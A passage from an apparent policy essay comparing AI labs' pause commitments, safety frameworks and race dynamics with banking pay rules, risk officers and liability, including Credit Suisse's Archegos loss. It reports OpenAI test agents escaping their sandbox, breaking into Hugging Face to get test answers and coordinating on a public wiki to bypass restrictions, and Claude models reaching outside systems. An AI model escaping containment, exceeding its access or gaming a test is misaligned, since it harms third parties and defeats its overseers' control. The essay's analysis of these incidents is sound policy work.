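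It is also evidence that the first pause ended too early. Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the August improvements were insufficient, and OpenAI's later findings support this. After July, the company closed many of its research network's outside connections but kept some for services such as logging and authentication. It then had its own agents attack these services, and the agents found gaps in nearly all of them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026).

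On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed training, this time without internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). In July and August it had restarted after fixing the weaknesses it knew of, but by October it no longer assumed that it knew about all of them. The company plans to keep its most capable models offline during training until it has safeguards it considers sufficient.

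Rules about stopping a run depend on staff reporting what they see, and OpenAI's staff may now be less willing to do so. In October the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They wrote that the company's messages about their dismissal had chilled its culture of open disagreement about safety. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, which he described as part of his job. OpenAI replied that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but in either case an employee who notices something odd may hesitate to report it.

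### Astra and the written policy

OpenAI also had a written policy, the Preparedness Framework, that was supposed to make it slow down before anything went wrong. This is a safety framework, meaning a company's own rules on which AI capabilities are dangerous and what it will do if its models reach them. A model can reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

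On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule this out for Astra, its next major model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed the model's development, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first model to do so. It reported in *Path to Astra* that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks. It also limited access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

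Two things led OpenAI to slow down in the same month, and the company cites both. The dates partly distinguish their effects. The two-week pause began in late July, before the finding about Astra, and the September pause also followed an escape. The policy explains the extra restrictions on Astra.

The policy had done little to prevent the July incident. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level below Critical, and the research model was never meant for release. In February, safety experts had accused the company of leaving out safeguards that the framework required for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do so. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) pointed out that the July agents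 reportedly ran on their own for days, so they would seem to meet that condition too. A company can argue for months about whether a written condition applies to a model, but it is much harder to argue that a sandbox is secure after agents have left it and broken into another firm.

The incident also led OpenAI to start rewriting the framework itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company announced the rewrite in August and said the new version would cover training as well as release.

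The best argument for the policy is that it slowed Astra before that model had harmed anyone. "Cannot rule out" is a demanding standard because it requires the company to show that a model is safe enough. But OpenAI applied it less than three weeks after admitting to the attack on Hugging Face, and no one knows whether it would have read its test results as cautiously in June.

On balance, the near miss seems to have changed OpenAI's behaviour more than the policy did. ("Near miss" is a little generous, since Hugging Face did suffer a break-in.) The agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and agents with the same access and a more harmful goal could have done far more damage. The improvements also mostly address agents escaping onto the internet, which is the kind of accident that happened. A company that tightens its rules only after a near miss is relying on a near miss happening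 before a disaster, and for some dangers the first event might be a disaster.

### Incidents that nobody had noticed

By late September OpenAI had acknowledged dozens more cases, beyond the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents being tested had acted online without permission. Some of these affected government websites in the United States and Australia. Its agents had also been coordinating on a public German wiki, where they were still active in June (eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*). OpenAI had said on 28 July that it knew of nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in, which may well have been true, but it plainly had not yet found all the cases.

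Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity tests in July and August. The company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached real systems outside the test, 北京商报 reported. All three happened at outside evaluators with misconfigured network isolation. Two companies did not know the models had entered their systems until Anthropic told them.

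Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a company that completed 10,000 runs would have an 81% chance of seeing no escapes. If it saw none, its staff would naturally conclude that their sandbox worked. The true rate may be higher, because this one counts only the incidents that Anthropic found.

Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and pausing non-essential training, according to 北京商报. In August, however, it had said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)).

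## Anthropic's pause commitment and the argument from competition

OpenAI paused training in 2026 after its agents had escaped. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, before anything went wrong. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that one company cannot make AI safe by stopping while its rivals carry on. It still delayed its next model that November.

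### The promise of 2023

Anthropic made its pause commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework first published in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into numbered "AI Safety Levels". If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company had to move up to a stricter level. If it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, it committed to pause development and deployment until it had done so, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company repeated the commitment in the second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024).

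A promise to pause is most useful when a company makes it early. With no launch date to meet in 2023, Anthropic's managers could decide when they ought to stop. But they detailed only the lower safety levels and left level 4 and above largely undefined, so they had promised to wait for safeguards that nobody had yet specified.

The policy had some effect. Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, and says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

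Anthropic also loosened the rules in other ways, which it lists in its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). After finishing one round of tests three days late, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. In the month it activated level 3, it excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that level 3 security had to stop. Like NASA's O-ring waivers, each change was minor and most came with a reason.

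### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic attributed the significant change in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to "a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely.

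Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. Its tests had been ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had done less than it had hoped. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND had described a standard of security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

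That last reason also supports keeping the promise, because a commitment to pause until safeguards exist is meant for the case in which they don't. Anthropic could answer that a promise it expects to break is worse than none. It also points out that it could have defined the later levels so loosely that compliance was easy, and chose not to. That is a fair defence of its honesty, but the company still removed the constraint at about the time it might have begun to hold it back.

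### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now separates what the company plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix contains a few promises that depend on its competitors, mostly about "highly capable" models. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, defines these as models that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that coincide with a doubling in the pace of AI progress plausibly explained by automated research.

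| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it does |
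| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Anything else | No fixed promise, though it "would strongly consider pausing" |

A close race that includes one careless company falls into the last row. Suppose Anthropic has three close rivals and thinks each has an 80% chance of being careful, independently of the others. The chance that all three are careful is 0.8³, or 51%, so Anthropic would not have strong evidence that they all are. Anthropic has therefore promised least in the situation that most worries people who study AI races.

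Anthropic did add a check for cases where it decides to go ahead largely because other companies would create the danger anyway. It must explain the comparison in a published risk report, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve. This amounts to a written procedure for knowingly accepting the risk.

OpenAI had added a clause about rivals to its own Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

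OpenAI has to keep its safeguards unless it can show that a rival has changed the situation, while Anthropic may proceed unless it can show that its rivals are far behind or all careful. When nobody is sure what rivals are doing, which is most of the time, OpenAI's wording is stricter. But OpenAI's promise to be safer than a careless rival is easy to keep. If the rival's filters stopped half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could keep the promise with filters that stopped 51%.

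### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known formal model of Anthropic's worry. In it, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability s.

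A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is how much the team minds losing. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster.

Take two firms that know each other's skill. The leader is ahead by 0.3, and e is 0.6. The follower can win only if its safety is at least 0.3 below the leader's level, s. It can therefore expect at most s − 0.3 from overtaking, compared with 0.4s from letting the leader win. These are equal when s is 0.5. If the leader chose anything safer, the follower would cut corners to get past, so the leader stops at 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. In general the leader chooses

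s = lead / e,

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of only 0.12, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the firms minded losing half as much, the original lead of 0.3 would be enough for complete safety. (The numbers have no units and don't estimate any real risk.)

More rivals make the lead smaller. Suppose every firm's skill is a random number between 0 and 1 and each firm cares only about winning, so e is 1. Going from two firms to five then shrinks the average gap between the best and the second best from 1/3 to 1/6, and raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

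Armstrong and his colleagues were also surprised to find that information can make disaster more likely. If the same two firms know nothing about their own skill or each other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If they can see the gap in skill, the chance is 67%, because the leader keeps only as much safety as the gap allows, and the gap is below 0.5 in three races out of four. This finding concerns knowledge of how fast rivals are. Knowing that rivals are careful could have the opposite effect, and Anthropic's appendix relies on that.

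Using a later model, The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues found in *To Regulate or Not* (2020) that whether risk-taking harms society depends heavily on how long the race lasts. When a company can win quickly, those that ignore precautions win and society is worse off. In a long race, society would gain from more risk-taking under some conditions. Companies' interests conflict with society's only for some combinations of risk and timing, so a rule covering every AI race could do harm.

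Even the simpler model does not support the idea that competition leaves a company no choice. A company that is ahead can trade its lead for more safety, and how far it can do so depends on the size of the lead.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights, which a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

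Anthropic's staff will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Amodei called this an experiment and said the wait might grow longer. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety and security, after moving dozens earlier. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

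Anthropic's promises about rivals probably didn't require any of this. A few weeks earlier it had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research, so those promises may now apply. But Amodei also wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will catch up soon.

A company can slow down alone, at least for six weeks. Nobody forced Anthropic to wait, and OpenAI had held back some of its own training earlier in the year. If Anthropic's lead is three months, it was prepared to give up nearly half of it.

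Anthropic may have given up less than that suggests. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company had released two new models on 9 November and, like OpenAI in September, withdrew nothing from sale.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait has a larger effect, presumably because it applies again to each new model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks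 later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. These are medians of very wide ranges.

Measuring the pause by how much it delays AI overall leaves out part of what Anthropic wanted from it. A hundred extra people working on security and alignment for six weeks do about twelve person-years of work. If they fix a serious weakness, the pause was worthwhile even if it delays AI overall by only three days.

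Outsiders can't yet tell how much the pause really delays Anthropic. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent this time on later stages of training anyway. Another pointed out that moving so many researchers is a sacrifice, which is harder to explain as publicity. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic may be able to find out.

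### Asking for a speed limit

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Amodei called for a slowdown in September and outlined a federal law in November.

Under that law, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.

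Amodei wants every company to wait at least 60 days, but Anthropic will wait only 14 on its own. This fits the competition explanation, since a company loses less by being cautious if its rivals have to be cautious too. The 14-day wait is still a sacrifice, which a request alone would not be. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and of white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

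In December, Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. There are good reasons for suspicion. Large companies can afford assessments and evaluators more easily than new ones, and a speed limit might keep companies in their current order, with Anthropic near the front. Anthropic's shares had also begun trading less than two weeks before Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In that essay, he wrote that Anthropic's support for regulation had already brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture (Amodei, 2026).

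But a company seeking protection would probably ask for different terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws, and that complying with the federal law should not shield a company from lawsuits. Both terms would leave Anthropic exposed. The waiting period would also bind the leading companies first. Amodei's motives may well be mixed, but whatever they are, a waiting period would slow Anthropic as well as its rivals.

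### The case that the danger is exaggerated

Opponents of slowing can argue that AI developers are not neglecting the risk, because the evidence of danger is thin. Anthropic itself could not show whether its models made biological attacks much more likely. No AI system has caused a catastrophe, and forecasts of one rest on argument rather than past cases. Delay, however, does definite harm, as when Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

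A delay could lead to many deaths. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a six-week delay postpones this by six weeks, about 700,000 more people would die. If Lifland is right that the delay sets capabilities back by only two or three days, the number is about 40,000.

A small reduction in risk would still outweigh this. To save 700,000 lives on average, a delay has to reduce the chance of a disaster that kills all eight billion people by about 1 in 12,000. A sceptic can fairly object that anyone can invent a probability that small, and ask for evidence that six weeks of extra work reduces the risk at all. The argument is strong against delays in which companies do nothing useful, but weaker against time spent protecting a model from thieves, because the theft of a dangerous model is a familiar kind of crime.

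Opponents also argue that if American companies stop, an authoritarian state such as China may build the most powerful AI first. Amodei agrees with much of this. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly for that reason. He supports slowing down because he thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

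### Neglect or knowing acceptance

The leaders of AI companies keep describing the danger, so at first the companies do not seem to be neglecting it. In September Anthropic's head of alignment wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". A commenter on StanislavKrym's post put Amodei's repeated estimates of the chance of catastrophe at around 15% to 25%. A chance that high would be too likely to count as a tail risk.

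People can talk about a danger and still underestimate it. Amodei believes that companies can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with confidence how to align an AI far more capable than people. If that is right, managers who expect a few months of extra work to be enough are neglecting most of the risk.

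Some of their staff seem to agree. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Several thought executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. Others feared that executives would choose profit over safety, which assumes that the executives understand the risks. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones.

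OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Halting a release does not rule out harm, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

On balance, Anthropic is better described as knowingly accepting tail risk than as neglecting it. When it withdrew the pause commitment, it described a catastrophic risk and gave its rivals' behaviour as the reason for not promising to stop. AIG's managers never wrote anything like that about mortgages. Anthropic may still be underestimating how much work remains, in which case it has accepted a larger risk than it thinks.

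### Whether a careful company should stay in the race

Knowingly accepting a risk can be the right thing to do. Anthropic's defenders argue that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that the world is safer if a careful company is among the leaders. The commenter who cited Amodei's estimates argues, for example, that if AI has an 80% chance of going well when the careful company builds it first and a 60% chance when another company does, the careful company should not drop out.

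The example leaves out what the company does to the race. Say it has a chance w of finishing first, and its presence makes everybody hurry, which lowers the chance of a good outcome by a, whoever wins. If it takes part, the chance of a good outcome is

0.6 + 0.2w − a.

If it stays out, the chance is 0.6, so taking part is right only if a is less than 0.2w, which is 6.7 percentage points for a company with a one-in-three chance of winning. Mowshowitz essentially objects that a is large, because Anthropic's pursuit of more powerful AI encourages others to do the same.

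Amodei thinks Anthropic's presence also makes its rivals safer, which would make *a* smaller or even negative. He calls this a "race to the top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, which is real evidence of influence. But Anthropic's example can also lower rivals' standards, because a rival that copied Anthropic in 2026 would copy a policy without the pause commitment.

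Every company can also believe that it is the most careful one, and if they all stay in the race for that reason, at most one of them is right. Pay, pride and share price would distort a company's estimate that it is 20 points safer than its rivals. The argument also does not justify going as fast as possible, because a company that stays in the race to make it safer has a reason to give up some of its lead, as Anthropic did.

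Lifland's group would go much further, pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international agreement, because it thinks years of slower progress are necessary, and the American lead over China is far shorter than that. But if China seemed determined to race whatever the United States offered, the group would have development resume, as slowly as possible without losing the race, while the United States tried to slow China down.

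## Changes to bankers' pay, risk control and personal liability

A company that stays in a race can still change how it makes decisions. Banks have deferred bonuses so that they can cancel them if a bet goes wrong, and have appointed risk officers to restrain traders. Laws have also made bankers and shareholders personally liable when a bank fails. The evidence is weakest for the pay rules, although regulators relied heavily on them after 2008.

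### Holding back bonuses

A bank that defers a bonus pays part of it over several years and can cancel the unpaid part if the banker's decisions turn out badly. A clawback lets the bank demand back money it has already paid. Both should matter to traders like those on Citigroup's CDO desk.

The UK has required banks to defer part of senior bankers' bonuses since 2010, but it loosened the rules in October 2025. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) cut the minimum deferral period for senior risk-takers to four years, from seven for some top managers and five for most others. Banks must defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that.

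If a top manager gets a £1m bonus, the bank now has to hold back £468,000 of it. If it pays this in four equal yearly instalments, it has only £117,000 left to cancel after the third. Under the strictest of the old rules, it would have held back £600,000, paid none of it before the third year, and still had about £480,000 left to cancel after that year's instalment.

The regulator based the four-year period on a study of how long bad decisions take to come to light. It found that 70% of bad outcomes in recent years had emerged within four years, but fewer than half within three. These figures cannot include disasters that have yet to happen, and tail risks can take much longer than four years to emerge. If a trader holds a position with a 1% chance of disaster each year, the chance of getting through four years safely is 0.99⁴, or about 96%. Over seven years it is still 93%, so the trader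 would usually have kept everything even under the old rule.

The regulator replies that banks can cut other pay the person is still owed, and that it expects them to freeze payments to anyone under investigation. It also wanted to bring British rules closer to those abroad so that British banks could compete for staff. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pause commitment, though it cited competition from other companies rather than other countries.

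In 2010, the US Congress ordered regulators to write a rule against bank pay that encourages inappropriate risks. They proposed versions in 2011, 2016 and 2024, the last without the Federal Reserve, but have not adopted any.

### What the pay rules achieved

The most favourable evidence comes from the UK's first pay code. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, found that British banks' contribution to the risk of the whole financial system rose after 2010, but less than that of other British firms. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, a Bank of England paper, describes this finding as a decrease, which overstates the code's success. British banks also had to hold more capital in these years, so the pay code may not fully explain the smaller rise.

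The European Union went further in 2013 and capped bonuses at 100% of fixed pay, or 200% with shareholder approval. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2023), in *Compensation Regulation in Banking*, found that banks responded by raising fixed pay. They saw no fall in the risks banks took, though they call this evidence only suggestive. According to IWH's *Study on Europe's top bankers*, they compared directors whose pay had to change with directors whose pay already complied. The sample was 130 directors at 45 institutions, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

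A cap on bonuses can weaken deferral. Suppose a bank changes a banker's pay from a €1m salary and a €3m bonus to €2m of each. Total pay is the same, but the guaranteed part has doubled and the bank has a third less to defer or cancel. The UK scrapped its version of the cap in October 2023.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025) claims that no empirical evidence shows pay restrictions to be necessary or sufficient to limit bank risk. That seems to understate the British study's evidence a little, but nobody has shown that pay rules alone cut tail risk by much. We should expect roughly this if most bankers before 2008 misjudged the danger, or if banks found ways round the rules.

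### Banks with stronger risk managers

A good risk officer can help if they see the danger and have the power to stop traders, whether the traders are gambling or simply wrong. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) tested whether American banks with stronger risk managers suffered smaller tail losses. It studied 72 listed banking groups, which held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

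For each bank and year they collected six facts from public filings:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

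They combined these six facts into an index using principal component analysis, which picks the weights that capture as much of the facts' shared variation as possible. This meant they did not have to decide which facts mattered most.

They measured tail risk as the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about twelve days. The typical figure was 4.7%. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had 10.6% less tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, the reduction was between 5.4% and 13.2%, depending on the statistical model. A 13.2% reduction would lower the average loss on a bad day from 4.7% to about 4.1%.

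That is a modest improvement in something that happens a dozen times a year, and it is weak evidence about losses that come once in fifty years. The results for the crisis are more relevant here, but one of them, that banks with stronger risk managers owned fewer risky mortgage securities, was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the very largest banks holding disproportionately more of these securities.

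Having a chief risk officer was not enough to keep a bank safe. Only 40% of the banks had one in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, when many lost heavily.

A bank's caution might also explain both its low risk and its strong risk officer, in which case the officer need not have reduced the risk. There is some evidence for this, since banks with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. This helps explain why the same banks tended to do badly in both crises, and it suggests that a bank's general attitude to risk shapes both the risks it takes and how well it controls them.

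Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences between banks. They also used one year's index to predict the next year's risk. But a bank that has just had a scare may cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. After further tests, they concluded that such changes in attitude could not entirely explain their results, but conceded that their effect is very hard to separate from that of stronger risk management. Banks with large derivatives businesses also tended to have stronger risk managers, presumably because they needed them, and this would bias the results the other way, making risk managers look less useful than they are.

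Strong risk officers probably help, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. Credit Suisse lost billions on one client despite having risk officers, limits and a special committee.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. Credit Suisse earned $16m in revenue from Archegos in 2020 and lost about $5.5bn when Archegos collapsed in March 2021, according to the bank's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021). The loss equalled about 344 years of that revenue. Even with no costs, serving Archegos on those terms made sense only if the chance of such a loss was below about 0.3% a year.

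Archegos bet on shares through swaps. The bank paid Archegos when the shares rose, and Archegos paid the bank when they fell. Archegos also put down a deposit, called initial margin, in case it could not pay. In 2019 the bank agreed to cut the deposit from an average of 20% of each position to 7.5%, after Archegos argued that another bank charged less.

The deposit was also fixed in dollars, at $7.5m on a $100m position. If the shares rose by half, the same $7.5m had to cover a $150m position, and a 10% fall would then cost twice the deposit. The bank had identified a software fix costing about $150,000, but the business never paid for it.

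Credit Suisse's controls detected the danger. One limit allowed a potential loss of $20m if Archegos defaulted, and by August 2020 the bank's model estimated that loss at nearly $530m. Staff had stopped trusting the model after the bank changed its method that January, so they discounted the warning. Another limit allowed a loss of $250m in a simulated market crash, but in July the simulation showed $828m. The trading side of the bank asked to replace the test, called "Severe Equity Crash", with a milder one called "Bad Week". The risk department agreed, but Archegos still exceeded the limit. In early 2021 the department downgraded Archegos's credit rating and raised both limits.

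The bank could have demanded a bigger deposit from Archegos at three days' notice. Staff took comfort from this right but saw using it as a "nuclear" option, because they feared losing the client. In February 2021 the bank's engineers calculated that the rules it already applied to Archegos's ordinary share account would require $3bn more for the swaps. The head of the risk unit inside the business asked for gentler terms, which came to about $1.3bn. Archegos ignored the offer. In March a committee of senior executives decided to ask for $250m if Archegos still did not respond, but the bank never collected it. Over the next two weeks the bank paid Archegos $2.4bn of its gains, as the contract required.

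The head of that risk unit had spent years selling the bank's services to Archegos and had no background in risk management. An analyst in the separate credit risk department complained in 2020 that the unit was "run by a salesperson learning the role". The analyst's supervisor agreed, but more senior people did not act urgently. The investment bank's chief executive and the group's chief risk officer could not recall hearing of Archegos until the evening of 24 March, after it had said it could not pay.

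In March 2020 another fund, Malachite, defaulted and cost Credit Suisse $214m, after bringing in $6.9m over the whole relationship. The bank investigated and set up the committee to review clients that posed large risks for little revenue. The committee discussed Archegos at its first meeting, in September 2020, but set no deadline for reducing the risk. Credit Suisse's investigators concluded that the committee had falsely reassured its members that somebody was managing the problem.

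Archegos had told the bank's credit risk department that its other banks required larger deposits and adjusted them as its positions changed, but nobody passed this on to senior managers. Archegos already had the best terms available, so it had little reason to leave over a moderate increase, which makes competition a weak explanation for the bank's timidity. Larger deposits did not fully protect the other banks, since Nomura lost about $2.9bn, but Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo reported only immaterial losses.

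The investigators found no fraud or ill intent by the bank's staff, and judged that nobody there fully appreciated the risk. The bank's board had hired the investigators, and a bank facing angry shareholders may prefer a finding of incompetence to one of recklessness. Still, the pattern fits neglect better than a calculated gamble, because the bank stood to gain only $16m a year. Unlike Citigroup, Credit Suisse then punished people. It dismissed nine and cancelled or clawed back $70m in bonuses (Fortune, 2021). That sum was 1.3% of the loss, and the prospect of such penalties had evidently not deterred anyone.

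### Bankers with more to lose

Personal liability raises the amount that a decision-maker can lose. Its effect is hard to test, because cautious people may choose jobs or partnerships that expose them to more of it. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) addresses this problem by using the marriage records of New England bankers between 1867 and 1880.

Creditors could once claim property that a banker's wife had brought to the marriage. New laws protected that property, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect. Two managers with the same salary at the same kind of bank could therefore have very different amounts at stake, depending on when they married. In a hypothetical case where each manager had $10,000 and his wife had another $10,000, the one who married before the change could lose $20,000, while the other could lose only $10,000.

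Banks whose managers had married after such a law borrowed more relative to their capital and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They were slower to admit losses, and they lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest for the men whose liability had fallen most. Managers who married later may also have been younger and less experienced, but that alone would not explain this pattern. This is the best evidence here that a correction changed how much risk people took, although it concerns small banks whose managers knew their borrowers.

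American bank shareholders could also lose more than they had invested. Under double liability, which covered national banks from the 1860s until the 1930s, the owner of a share with a face value of $100 could have to pay up to another $100 if the bank failed. Many states, but not all, had similar laws for their own banks. In *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks whose shareholders had only limited liability were 29% more likely to get into distress than those with double liability. Thousands of banks still failed despite double liability, however, and the United States came to rely on deposit insurance instead.

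In the worked example of a risky AI release, a firm worth $100bn took a 0.5% risk of disaster to gain $0.6bn. If its shareholders had to contribute another $100bn after a disaster, the expected loss would be

0.5% × $200bn = $1bn,

and the firm would wait, unless its managers badly underestimated the odds. Extra liability might also give shareholders a reason to check what the managers believe, as long as the shareholders are rich enough to pay and cannot sell their shares before the disaster.

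### Shares and clawbacks at AI companies

AI companies already defer pay in a sense, because they pay many of their staff partly in shares or similar stakes that employees usually come to own over several years. But staff can often sell long before anyone knows how dangerous the technology is. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6bn of shares at a $500bn valuation. Holding on to the shares would not necessarily make staff careful either, since banks whose chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders did no better than other banks in the 2008 crisis.

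Little is publicly known about whether any AI company would take back pay from a manager whose release did serious harm. US stock exchanges require listed companies to recover executives' bonuses that were based on accounts the company later had to correct, but releasing a dangerous model would not trigger that rule. OpenAI has shown that tougher terms are possible, though it used them for a bad purpose. Until May 2024, its exit agreements allowed it to cancel the shares of former employees who refused to promise not to criticise it. Altman apologised, said OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's shares this way, and dropped the terms.

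Deferring a manager's pay cannot add much punishment for a loss that also destroys the firm. The manager's unsold shares would be worthless anyway, and only the firm's creditors would be left to try to recover money already paid to the manager.

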